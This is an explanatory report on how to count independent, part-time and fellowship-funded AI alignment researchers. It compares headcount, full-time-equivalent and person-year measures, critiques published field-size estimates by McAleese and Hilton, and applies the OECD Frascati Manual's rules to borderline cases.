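# Counting independent and part-time AI alignment researchers funded by small grants and fellowships

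## Who these researchers are and what a count of them measures

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. This wording comes from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations pay staff to do much of the work. Other people do it on grants that last a few months, in mentored fellowships, or in the evenings around an unrelated job. They are hard to count because they are on no alignment organisation's payroll, often work for only part of a year or week, and move from one kind of support to another.

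An independent researcher does alignment research without an employer or university post that pays for it. They may live on a grant, savings or wages from other work. A fellow takes part in a time-limited research programme with a mentor. Some programmes call their fellows "scholars".

### A grantee, a fellow and an engineer

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported the researcher Logan Smith for two years with a stipend of $40,000 every six months, according to a report on the fund by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Smith's team worked on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret, and published at about the same time as the AI company Anthropic released similar work. Four such stipends support one person and, if the work is full-time, pay for two years of it. The arithmetic below uses a hypothetical grantee with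 a single stipend who works full-time for 26 weeks, from 2 March to 30 August 2026.

In this example, the fellow joins the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, and works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, from 8 June to 30 August. A mentor from an established research group meets the fellow for at least an hour a week. At the end, the fellow presents the results at a symposium and returns to a degree program.

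The engineer has a permanent job writing software unrelated to alignment. For 14 weeks, from 12 January to 19 April 2026, the engineer also works ten hours a week on a team project at AI Safety Camp (AISC), an online programme. The team meets weekly, and its members choose their other hours. No one pays the engineer for this research, so the engineer counts as an independent researcher despite having a salary.

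### Where the support comes from

LTFF was for years an obvious place for someone like the grantee to apply. According to EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation that housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, or roughly $42,000 a grant. That average is close to one of Smith's stipends, but not all the money went on stipends, so the number of grants is a poor estimate of the number of researchers. Zhang and colleagues also describe grants of $1,500 for renting computer chips and $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, as well as a year's support for someone making YouTube videos about AI safety.

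The fund's managers announced its closure on 11 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He also cited legal friction, because grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent body. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

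Applicants can now turn to two main successors to LTFF. EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the day LTFF closed, with a seed grant of about $0.9 million from LTFF's remaining money. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* puts the typical grant at $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund may support fewer lone researchers than LTFF did, since EA Funds argued in its launch post that the field already has plenty of programmes for developing people but lacks organisations.

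The other successor is Lightcone Commons, a platform run by Oliver Habryka, who was also an LTFF manager. Evaluators rank projects by priority, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and funders who want the same project split its cost. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due by 23 October 2026 and further rounds about every three months. Individuals are eligible, although Habryka warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. The platform imported almost all LTFF applications whose applicants had agreed to share them. LTFF kept considering the same applications for part of its remaining $2.8 million, so one person's request could be in both systems.

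MATS offers more structure than a grant. Its fellows receive a stipend, housing, meals, a computing budget, a mentor and a research manager. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows, the largest to that date, and a commitment of 40 hours a week, or 20 in exceptional cases. The programme is moving to three cohorts a year, and it planned ten weeks for its first autumn cohort, which began on 28 September 2026. Not every fellow does alignment research in the narrow sense, since MATS also has tracks for policy, biosecurity and founding organisations.

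After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 75% go on to one, according to MATS (2026), and extensions make up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. These figures are consistent. If 75 of every 100 fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the extensions add 1,950 weeks to the main programme's 1,200 and make up 62% of the total. Counting MATS as a 12-week course therefore leaves out more than half of the research time it funds.

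AI Safety Camp (AISC) asks for much less of a participant's week and pays little or nothing. It told applicants for the 2026 edition that project leads must give at least ten hours a week, and at that time it had no money for stipends. The organisers recruit project leads, help them improve their plans, and let them choose their own team members. AISC's *Funding case* presents the flexible hours as a way for people to take part alongside a degree or a day job. Some teams on the 2026 list are testing classifiers that monitor AI models for dangerous behaviour, and a count of alignment researchers would include teams like these but leave out those making short videos or organising protests.

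Several other programmes support people in similar ways:

- LASR Labs ran for 13 weeks from 20 July 2026, with teams of three or four each writing a paper.
- ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship* lasted ten weeks in Cambridge, from 6 July to 11 September.
- Anthropic started a cohort of its own safety fellows on 20 July.
- SPAR is part-time, and SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gives a range of 5 to 20 hours a week.
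- Pivotal and PIBBSS also run research fellowships.

### Five measures, five answers

How many researchers are the grantee, the fellow and the engineer? The answer depends on the measure.

Headcount is the number of different people who did any qualifying work in a stated period or on a stated date. For 2026, the headcount is three. It gives the engineer's 140 hours the same weight as the grantee's thousand hours.

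Full-time equivalent (FTE) expresses an amount of work as the number of people who would do it working full-time for the whole period. With a full-time week of 40 hours, the grantee and the fellow are each 1 FTE while they are working, and the engineer is 0.25. All three figures are lower over the full year, because each of them works for only part of it.

A person-year is one person working full-time for one year. Someone's contribution in person-years is the number of weeks they worked divided by 52, times their weekly hours divided by 40.

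| | Grantee | Fellow | Engineer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked in 2026 | 26 | 12 | 14 | |
| Hours a week | 40 | 40 | 10 | |
| FTE while working | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | |
| Person-years | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

A snapshot count covers only the researchers active on one date, and it can be in people or in FTE. On 1 February only the engineer is working, so the snapshot is one person and 0.25 FTE. By 1 April the grantee has started, which makes two people and 1.25 FTE. On 1 July the grantee and the fellow are working, which is again two people but 2 FTE. On 1 October nobody is working.

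The annual-average count is the number of person-years worked in a year, which equals the average number of FTEs active during it. Over the year, the three people supply 0.25 FTE for seven weeks, 1.25 for the next seven, 1 for seven more, 2 for twelve weeks in the summer and nothing for the remaining nineteen. That adds up to 41.5 full-time weeks, or an average of 0.80 FTE over 52 weeks. Counting the three researchers as three full-time staff would overestimate the work by a factor of almost four.

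The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a set of international guidelines for statistics on research and development in all fields, defines both headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE). It also separates internal personnel, whom the organisation under study employs, from external personnel who contribute to its research. A grantee who works at home on their own project is hard to place in either group, since there may be no organisation to report them.

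Headcount is just as poor a guide to the amount of work done when comparing whole programmes. When fundraising for its 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that full funding would support more than 150 people over three months. At ten hours a week for 14 weeks, 150 people would contribute about 10 person-years. That is a little over a third of the work done by the 120 fellows in MATS's summer cohort, who contribute nearly 28 person-years in 12 weeks, before any extensions.

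### Choosing a measure

People often want a count in order to judge how neglected alignment is, meaning how little effort goes into it compared with its importance or with the effort that goes into making AI more capable. The annual-average count suits this purpose best because it measures the amount of work. Headcount would make the field look better staffed than it is, and more so as short programmes multiply. But the annual average treats four people working ten hours a week as equal to one person working forty. The four may get less done, since each has to keep up with the literature and remember where the project stood a week ago, though they may also try four different ideas. A careful estimate of neglectedness would therefore give both the headcount and the person-years.

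Funders planning grants need to count person-years, because a stipend pays for time. In an appeal for donations, the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that $1 million would pay for roughly 10 person-years at typical stipends of about $100,000 a year. It expected that to support 5 to 10 people in training or changing career, plus 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. At the same rate, the $35 million the fund spent over its nine-year history would pay for 350 person-years, or about 440 at Smith's rate of $80,000. That averages 40 to 50 researchers at a time. The true figure must be lower unless stipends were usually well below Smith's, because the fund also paid for tuition, computing, outreach and work on subjects other than AI.

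Someone running a programme needs to know how many people are in it at its peak. MATS needs mentors, desks and beds for 120 fellows in July, and it can't plan for that using their annual total of 28 person-years.

Tracking the field's capacity over time also requires the annual average. A snapshot takes less work, since it needs no record of when each person started and stopped, but the result can depend on the date chosen. In the first week of August 2026, the summer fellows of MATS, ERA, LASR Labs and Anthropic were all at work. According to MATS, its autumn programme ends on 4 December and its winter programme starts on 19 January 2027, so on 20 December its only remaining fellows will be those on extensions. An analyst who took one snapshot in August and the next in December could wrongly report a collapse. Using the same date every year removes most of that problem, but programmes change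 their calendars. For example, 2026 is the first year in which a snapshot in early November would include a MATS cohort.

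## How published counts have treated people without an employer

Most attempts to estimate the size of the field start with organisations. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated on Twitter that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people. He later called this figure off-the-cuff and raised it to 300. Counting by group leaves out independent researchers, who belong to none. More careful counts use a table of named organisations, which includes independents only if the analyst adds a row for them.

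In 2022 and 2025, Stephen McAleese published tables that count "AI safety" researchers. Between those dates, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours published an estimate of their number that drew partly on the first table. McAleese treats "AI safety" as another name for alignment and defines it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

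### The "Other" row of 2022

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) has 22 rows for technical research, which add up to 277 people. McAleese rounds this to 300. The largest row is "Other", with 80 people and a range of 15 to 150. That is 29% of the 277, and more than the rows for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The people in this row come from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. McAleese began by collecting the site's posts and counting the different authors. On 30 September 2022, two days after McAleese's post appeared, Thomas Kwa pointed out in a comment that most of these authors were not independent, so the table counted them twice. Kwa went through eight authors from that year's top posts. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research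 Institute (MIRI) and Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind. Neel Nanda was the only one Kwa could identify as independent.

McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and kept only those who worked at none of the listed organisations. That left about 80 people, of three kinds:

- independent researchers, such as John Wentworth
- participants in programmes such as MATS and Refine
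- master's and PhD students working on AI safety, such as Marius Hobbhahn

This dealt with the double counting, but the row still can't be used as a count of independent researchers. A PhD student whose university pays for the research isn't independent, and McAleese doesn't break the row down. Kwa recalled that MATS had about 31 fellows that summer. If all of them had posted on the forum, they would make up nearly two-fifths of the row.

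It is also unclear how much these people worked. McAleese meant to count full-time equivalents, but a list of authors doesn't show how many hours each person worked. He fitted a curve to the forum's data in which about 80 people had posted once in six months, 16 twice and 6 three times. Extending the curve gives about 115 authors in total, only about 35 of whom had posted more than once. If that is right, at least 45 of the 80 people in the "Other" row had written a single post in half a year. Some may have been working full-time on something long, but others probably had another job.

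An older count suggests the same. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech found 94 people who had posted on the forum since late 2018 and knew 37 of them (39%) to be full-time. At that rate, the "Other" row would contain 31 full-time researchers and 49 people with unknown hours. Leech may have missed some full-timers, but the 94 people he counted also included employees of alignment organisations, who are more likely to work full-time than people without an employer.

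The row also omits independent researchers who posted nothing on the forum in those months. McAleese's range of 15 to 150 is wide enough to allow for both overcounting and undercounting.

By a rough calculation, people without a listed organisation, counted in the "Other" row, account for 64% of the variance in McAleese's total. McAleese's overall range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds of every row, which assumes that every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their variances add up instead, and each variance is roughly proportional to the square of the width of the range. The "Other" range is 135 wide, which gives 18,225, and the squares for the remaining 21 rows add up to 10,040. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, had already told McAleese that a better estimate of independent technical researchers seemed both important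 and feasible.

### Hilton's combined estimate

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, combined three separate estimates to get a total of about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the FTEs were in technical research.

One of the three estimates used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field run by Issa Rice. Hilton estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation in the database from the staff and researchers listed. Another estimate adapted Leech's model, which puts independent researchers and the staff of dedicated organisations in a single category, then adds a share of academic computer science. The last adapted McAleese's 2022 table.

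| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (mean) | 90% interval | Where independents are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | Nowhere, unless the database gives them an organisation |
| Leech | 580 | 125–1,848 | Mixed in with staff |
| McAleese (2022) | 267 | 110–552 | In the "Other" row |

Hilton combined the estimates with a geometric mean: multiply the three numbers and take the cube root. For technical research this gives

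(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312.

The same calculation for governance and strategy, with means of 151, 100 and 81, gives 107. Adding the technical estimate brings the total to 419, of which 74% is technical, matching the published figures. An ordinary average of the technical estimates would be higher, at 348, because it gives more weight to the high figure from Leech's model. For the confidence interval, Hilton assumed approximately lognormal distributions, which extend further above the median than below it.

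If Hilton's minor changes to McAleese's table left the 80 people in "Other" alone, removing them lowers the estimate based on that table from 267 to 187, but lowers the combined figure by only 35, from 312 to 277. Adding the same 80 to the AI Watch estimate, which had no obvious place for them, would raise the combined figure to 350. How much independents add to Hilton's total is therefore a by-product of the averaging and doesn't indicate how many there were.

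Hilton's rules about whom to include also conflict with one of the sources. He excluded people who were still building skills for a future role, which describes some fellows and grantees, whereas McAleese's row included participants in training programmes if they had posted on the forum.

Hilton warned that his estimate from AI Watch would be too low if the database lacked some organisations, and too high if it counted people more than once or kept those who had left the field. There was evidence of some of these problems. Leech had found 778 people in AI Watch in 2020, many of them inactive or working on other existential risks, and dated its last big update to 2018. In November 2022 a commenter called jskatt could not find ARC, Conjecture or several well-known researchers in the database. One of the missing people was Wentworth, whom McAleese had used as an example of an independent researcher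 and who was by far the most frequent poster in McAleese's forum data.

Hilton spent about two days on his estimate of 400. An earlier version, which took three or four hours, gave 300, and he attributed the increase to better estimation rather than growth. He doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions, because 300 and 400 both describe a highly neglected field. That is a fair argument about the field as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many people are living on grants, since an error of 80 could be as large as the entire group.

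### The 2025 table

McAleese's second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts technical AI safety at about 600 FTEs. It lists far more organisations than the 2022 table but has no "Other" row.

McAleese's method of collecting data makes independent researchers hard to find. In replies on the EA Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he explained that he had searched for organisations with Google's Gemini Deep Research. He then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and chose a number by intuition. A person working alone on a six-month grant usually has no team page and may not call themselves an organisation.

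The table may still include a few people without an ordinary employer. Two rows are named individuals, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, with 1 FTE each. Yampolskiy, at least, isn't an independent researcher, because he is a professor at the University of Louisville. The table has no row for Wentworth.

McAleese counts 20 FTEs at MATS but doesn't say whether they are staff or fellows. If they are staff, the count leaves out the fellows, and many of the 20 probably run the programme rather than do research. If they are fellows, 20 looks low, because a cohort the size of the one in summer 2026 supplies about 73 person-years once six-month extensions are included. The same question applies to the 5 FTEs at PIBBSS and the 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety "and related programs". McAleese also counts 5 FTEs for a student team at Harvard, although students presumably fit research around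 their courses.

The figures for Apart Research are even harder to interpret. It runs hackathons, in which volunteers work on a project for a short time. McAleese counted 4 researchers there in 2022. The original version of the 2025 table listed it twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and a commenter asked whether one row was the core team and the other the volunteers. McAleese replied that the second row was a mistake. The corrected table has a single row of 30, and it is still unclear whether that includes any volunteers.

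This correction also explains why two totals are in circulation. The original post gave 645 FTEs. The corrected post gives 629, which matches the sum of its rows, although 645 still appears at the bottom of its table. Restoring the two Apart rows would give 649, so the original total was 4 too low for its own table.

Both totals include 25 FTEs in three rows that McAleese marks as having ended in 2024: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Removing them to count only people active in 2025 lowers the corrected total to 604, which is the number to compare with 2022.

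### Growth from 2022 to 2025

The count grew from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 30% a year. But the 2022 count includes 80 people in an "Other" category that no longer exists in 2025. Without them, the 2022 count is 197 and growth is 45% a year.

The two figures in that comparison still don't cover quite the same kinds of people. The 2025 table has rows for MATS, PIBBSS, the London programmes and two individuals, while in 2022 such people would have been in "Other", if they were counted at all. Removing the 37 FTEs in those rows lowers the 2025 figure to 567.

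McAleese also searched more widely the second time. Another 16 rows in the 2025 table, with 116 FTEs, are for groups that he says were founded in 2022 or earlier but that are missing from the 2022 technical table. The largest is Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which he lists with 20 FTEs and a founding date of 2018. Because these groups are counted only in 2025, comparing the two tables overstates the field's growth.

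| What the comparison includes | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals as published, active groups only | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Without the 2022 "Other" row | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| Also without programmes and named individuals in 2025 | 197 | 567 | 42% |
| Also without older groups missing from the 2022 table | 197 | 451 | 32% |

The last line is probably the fairest measure of how fast the listed organisations grew. It is close to the 30% from the published totals only because the missing category, which makes growth look too slow, happens to offset the longer list, which makes it look too fast.

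Even 32% may overstate the growth in people, because some people in the 2022 "Other" row later joined or founded organisations. Hobbhahn, McAleese's example of a student, later co-founded Apollo Research, which has 19 FTEs in the 2025 table. He was already doing alignment research in 2022, so leaving the "Other" row out of the comparison makes him look like a newcomer.

McAleese's data don't show what happened to the number of independents. If people like those in the "Other" row still numbered 80 in 2025, adding them to the 567 would give about 650. If they still made up 29% of the field, the total would be about 800.

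The same gap affects McAleese's check on his own forecast. In 2022 he fitted a growth curve to a table that still included a row of 50 Alignment Forum authors, or 21% of its 237 researchers. The curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He compared this with the 2025 count of 604 and reported an error of about 20%. But the prediction includes growth in a group that the 604 almost entirely leaves out, so the forecast was further off than he reported.

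### Objections to the 2025 count

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. The commenter said this left out many academics who work on AI safety at institutions that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and that several Chinese groups were also missing. The figures for listed groups could also be wrong. McAleese had given CHAI 10 FTEs, while the commenter estimated about 18. Some staff at listed organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the commenter expected the omissions to have a larger effect.

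McAleese agreed, and said he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who studies language models and spends part of their time on alignment. He said he might add an "other" category, but the corrected table doesn't have one. He had expected this kind of gap before. In a comment on a 2024 EA Forum question about an older estimate of 400 people, he suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations.

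Another objection concerned McAleese's figures for past years. His 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new one showed more than 100 for the same year. The commenter noticed that such revisions always went upwards. Perhaps McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%.

McAleese explained that he had added organisations and simplified the model. In the old model, an organisation grew steadily from its founding to its present size, while in the new one it has its present size from the start. The new model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

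The change of model can account for the whole revision to the 2016 figure. The groups in the 2025 table that existed by 2016 now total 108 FTEs. If each had started with one person and grown steadily, they would have had about 33 FTEs in 2016, which is again below 50. So the revised graph is poor evidence that today's total is far too low.

The tables are better evidence. The 16 older groups missing from the 2022 table now have 116 FTEs. If they had between half and all of that number in 2022, McAleese missed 58 to 116 people, or about 30% to 60% of the 197 he found at organisations. The true gap may have been somewhat smaller, because the "Other" row may have included some of their members. If the 2025 list is missing groups at a similar rate, an undercount of 50% is plausible. This estimate covers only people who belong to a group that someone could find.

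### Why conceptual work suffers most

Some alignment research needs large computing budgets or access to a company's models, but conceptual research needs much less. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, beliefs and plans. One person can work on it at home, so it is easier to do without an employer. The result is often a blog post or a set of notes, which makes the work harder for an analyst to notice.

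The 2025 table lists only three active groups in agent foundations: Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Together they account for 8 of the table's 604 FTEs, or 1.3%. Adding ten overlooked independent researchers would hardly change the total for the field, but would more than double the number in agent foundations. An omission of the same size among people who test language models would be easy to miss. The table is therefore less reliable for judging which kind of research is most neglected than for estimating the total.

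Surveys organised by subject are more likely to find people without an employer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into research agendas and gives rough FTE ranges for some of them, such as 10 to 50 for removing dangerous knowledge from models. The reviewers went through a year of Alignment Forum posts as well as academic papers, so a researcher could appear without an employer. But they spent only about two hours on each entry and focused on papers and blog posts, not private documents or chat servers. They tried to include early-stage ideas, but admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone could already write a paper on.

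The ranges also can't be added up to get a headcount. According to the review's *Methodology*, the same person can appear under several agendas, and a researcher's absence is not strong evidence about their relevance.

Figures can be uncertain even for a group that analysts have found, such as Dovetail. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* named four people in the group and gave a range of 1 to 10 FTEs. Its founder, Alex Altair, asked for a fifth name to be added and corrected the range to 2 FTEs, averaged over 2024. McAleese's table lists 5 for 2025. The group may have grown, or McAleese may have counted each person as full-time, in which case the figure is a headcount and overstates the amount of work by a factor of 2.5.

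### No comparable count for 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. The Arb review, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, estimates that the field was growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, McAleese's count of 604 would have grown to about 725 by September 2026. At the 30% a year implied by his published totals, it would be about 785.

Both projections extrapolate from a table that includes almost no independents. In 2026, an unusual year for independents, LTFF was closed and MATS was expanding, so the number of people on individual grants may have fallen while the number of fellows rose. A growth rate based on organisations can't reflect either change.

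## Deciding whom to count, and for what period

An analyst who collects names before deciding whom to count is likely to end up with a row like McAleese's "Other", which mixed grantees, fellows and doctoral students. His rule on hours was also ambiguous. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he said he would count only full-time researchers, then explained that two people working 20 hours a week could count as one. Taken literally, "full-time" excludes people who do alignment research only in the evenings, but his explanation would count each of them as a fraction of a full-time researcher.

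The analyst has to decide what counts as research, whether it must be paid, which organisation a fellow belongs to, what period the count covers and how much work a person must do to be counted. The OECD's Frascati Manual, which dates from 1963 and is now in its seventh edition, has rules for all of these. But the OECD wrote it for surveys of institutions, so only some of its rules suit a person working at home on a grant.

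### What counts as research

The OECD defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". This definition depends on the task someone performs, not their job title, degree, seniority or type of contract, and it can be applied to alignment researchers without changes. It includes a software engineer with no doctorate who designs experiments, and excludes the people who arrange a fellowship's housing.

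The work must also meet five criteria from the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), a chapter of the manual. It must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. "Systematic" means the researcher plans the work and keeps records. "Transferable" means the results can't remain only in the researcher's mind.

Those last two criteria settle some cases that would otherwise be hard to decide. One of the 72 early-cohort alumni MATS surveyed in 2024 had become a postdoc in another subject and wrote, "In my spare time, I continue to think about alignment research." By the OECD's criteria, this thinking isn't research until it becomes a planned project with results that other people can use.

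Learning is harder to classify. The OECD doesn't count vocational training, coursework, or copying existing work to gain knowledge as research. Reading counts only if it is for a specific research project. Attending a conference generally doesn't count, though presenting one's own research there may. So a grantee who spends six months reading textbooks and repeating published experiments as an exercise is not doing research. Testing a published result and finding that it doesn't hold up could be research, because the OECD accepts that a reproduction can be novel when it reveals discrepancies.

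Whether to include people who are in training or changing career has a large effect on any count based on grants. They made up most of the people LTFF expected to support with $1 million. Using the midpoints of LTFF's ranges, an analyst who counted everyone would report 11 researchers instead of 3.5.

Fellowships mix research with learning. One MATS alumnus complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took time away from research. The OECD would probably count both as research, since its list of research tasks includes planning projects and reporting on them, but it would leave out most seminars about other people's work. Nobody records a fellow's week in that much detail, so a workable rule is to count all the hours of a programme built around a research project and none of the hours of a taught course.

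### Paid and unpaid work

The OECD doesn't require researchers to be paid. A retired professor who still does research at their old university counts. A volunteer at a non-profit institution can also count, but only if they have skills comparable to an employee's, their work follows a plan that suits both sides, and the institution couldn't do the project without them.

The OECD requires even external personnel, such as consultants and some grant holders, to work as a fully integrated part of an institution's projects. This excludes people who work only on their own.

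Under the rules for doctoral students, a student whom a university pays to do research is internal, and one who does research for the university with outside money or no funding is external. A student who does only independent research is in neither group, even with a grant, although statisticians may still record the grant as research spending. If they treated alignment grantees the same way, they could count a $40,000 stipend as research spending without counting the person who receives it.

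The OECD's statistics exclude people who pursue their own research interests in their own time. Individuals can appear as funders of research but not as performers. Eurostat (2022), the European Union's statistical office, instead includes in its private non-profit sector research that individuals do entirely in their own time and at their own expense, or with "an uneconomic grant", which presumably means one too small to cover the real cost. That would include someone who lives on savings and posts on the Alignment Forum, and perhaps many grantees. But assigning these people to a sector doesn't help a statistical office find them if it sends its forms only to institutions.

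A count of alignment researchers should not require them to belong to an institution, and requiring them to be paid is a poor substitute. About 30% of the alumni in the MATS survey would have taken part without a stipend. If they had been unpaid, they might have done the same research, but a count limited to paid work would have excluded them. It is better to count people by the work they do and record separately whether anyone paid them for it.

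### Where a fellow belongs

A fellow can have a stipend from MATS, a mentor at an AI company and a place at a university. The OECD acknowledges that several institutions may report the same person. To avoid this when one organisation supplies people to another, the OECD says that only the organisation running the research should count them.

That rule is difficult to apply to fellowships. Some fellows work closely with the mentor's team, while others run their own project and see the mentor for an hour a week. The mentor's employer may list the first group on its team page but has little reason to list the second. It is simpler to count fellows in a separate category for the weeks of the fellowship than to assign them to the programme or the mentor's employer. The analyst notes both organisations beside each name, and can then subtract any fellow who also appears on a staff list.

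A doctoral student on a summer fellowship is a fellow for those weeks and an academic for the rest of the year. One MATS alumnus reported some friction with a supervisor after they "left for a bit to do stuff completely unrelated to my phd". If a survey of universities counts such a student as one full-time researcher all year, and a survey of fellowships adds 12 weeks of full-time work, the student accounts for 1.23 person-years. Checking the total against the OECD's cap of one FTE per person per year reveals the double counting, and this check works just as well for researchers without an institution.

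### The period and the minimum amount of work

The OECD describes three ways to take a headcount: the number of people active on a given date, the average during the year, or the total during the year. It prefers using the same date for every institution, chosen to account for seasonal variation. It warns that the yearly total is prone to double counting, because a person who works for two institutions appears in both returns.

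Counting people on a single date works for permanent staff but can miss those who work for a few months at a time. The grantee, the fellow and the engineer did 0.80 person-years of work in 2026, but their headcount on 1 October was zero. This breaks another OECD rule, that the number of FTEs should never exceed the headcount.

The total for a calendar year avoids the problem. Double counting is easier to correct here than in official statistics, because the analyst has a list of names and can look for repeats, while a statistical office often has only each institution's total. Work counts toward the year in which someone does it. The OECD points out that approval, payment and research can fall in different years. A grant approved in November 2026 for work from January to June 2027 adds nothing to the count for 2026.

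The OECD recommends leaving out anyone who spends less than 0.1 FTE on research over the year, or about 20 working days. The engineer's 140 hours at AISC come to 17.5 eight-hour days, so the rule would exclude the engineer and anyone else who did only the same 14 weeks at ten hours a week. For a camp of 150 such people, it would reduce the headcount by 150 but the amount of work by only 10 person-years.

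The OECD sets a threshold because very small contributions could greatly exaggerate the number of people in research. The concern is fair, but its threshold would exclude many of the part-time researchers whom organisation-based counts already miss. A minimum of 100 hours a year would include the engineer but still exclude someone who spends one weekend at a hackathon. The 100-hour figure is arbitrary, so an analyst should publish the headcount at both thresholds.

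Either minimum should apply to a person's total for the year. Someone who follows AISC with another 140-hour project has done 0.13 person-years of work, which meets even the OECD's minimum, though neither project would meet it alone.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

Under a narrow rule, the analyst counts people only while a grant or fellowship pays them to do alignment research full-time. Grant records and cohort lists often give the names and dates, so two analysts working separately should get similar answers. A funder or mentor has also judged each person's work worth supporting. Because everyone counted is full-time, their person-years are easy to add up and compare with an organisation's staff.

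Counting researchers only while a grant funds them mainly leads to an undercount, which changes with the supply of money. If a grantee continues on savings after a fund closes, the analyst will record a researcher leaving the field when only the payments have stopped. Conceptual researchers are especially likely to be missed in this way. The rule can also overcount, because a grant record describes what the grantee planned to do, and some grantees stop early or spend more of the time studying than they expected.

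The broad rule is to count anyone who regularly publishes alignment research, whoever pays for it. This rule relies on evidence that the work took place, and it includes people no funder has heard of. It also fits the OECD's principle that what people do matters more than their status.

But the analyst has to define "regularly", and the definition greatly affects the count. According to McAleese's curve for the Alignment Forum, requiring two posts in six months instead of one removes about 70% of the authors. The analyst also has to exclude authors whose employer pays for the research. Treating everyone who remains as full-time will overstate the amount of work.

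A rule based on output also misses people. In the MATS survey, 78% of alumni described their current work as alignment research, but only 68% had published any during or since the programme, so at least one in ten alumni was doing alignment research but had published none of it.

### Eight borderline cases

Counting hours avoids the worst of both errors. The analyst includes anyone who does at least 100 hours of alignment research in the calendar year, unless an employer or university post pays for those hours. Researchers may support themselves with grants, fellowships, savings or an unrelated salary. Each person counts as one in the headcount, but only the time they worked counts toward person-years.

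The table applies all three rules to eight people. For the broad rule, "regularly" means at least two public pieces of alignment research in the year.

| Person | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Hours rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upskilling grantee, studying machine learning full-time for six months | No: the grant is for study | No: no output | No, unless a research project follows |
| AISC participant with a full-time job, who does 140 hours and shares in one paper | No: part-time and unpaid | No: one output | Yes: 140 hours |
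| Doctoral student in another subject, on a 12-week summer fellowship that leads to one paper | Yes, for 12 weeks | No: one output | Yes, as a fellow for 12 weeks |
| Self-funded forum author, who works full-time and posts research every month | No: no grant | Yes | Yes |
| Grantee between grants, who works on savings for three months and has published three times this year | Not during the gap | Yes | Yes, for the weeks worked |
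| Alumnus with an unrelated job, who thinks about alignment in spare time and writes nothing | No | No | No: not yet research |
| Grantee who spends the whole year on one proof and publishes nothing | Yes | No: no output | Yes |
| Employee of an AI company, who does alignment research there and posts it every month | No: a salary pays for it | Yes, wrongly | No: belongs with staff |

The broad rule excludes some people whom the narrow rule counts. The doctoral student and the grantee with the unfinished proof pass only the narrow rule, and the forum author passes only the broad one. Combining the two lists would still miss the AISC participant. So an analyst can't treat the narrow count as a minimum and the broad count as a maximum.

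The hours rule is hard to apply because almost nobody publishes their hours. For a fellowship, the analyst can use the weekly commitment the programme asks for. For a forum author, the only way to find out may be to ask, and people who answer may overestimate. The narrow rule is much easier to check, so it makes sense to report funded full-time researchers as a separate line within the larger count.

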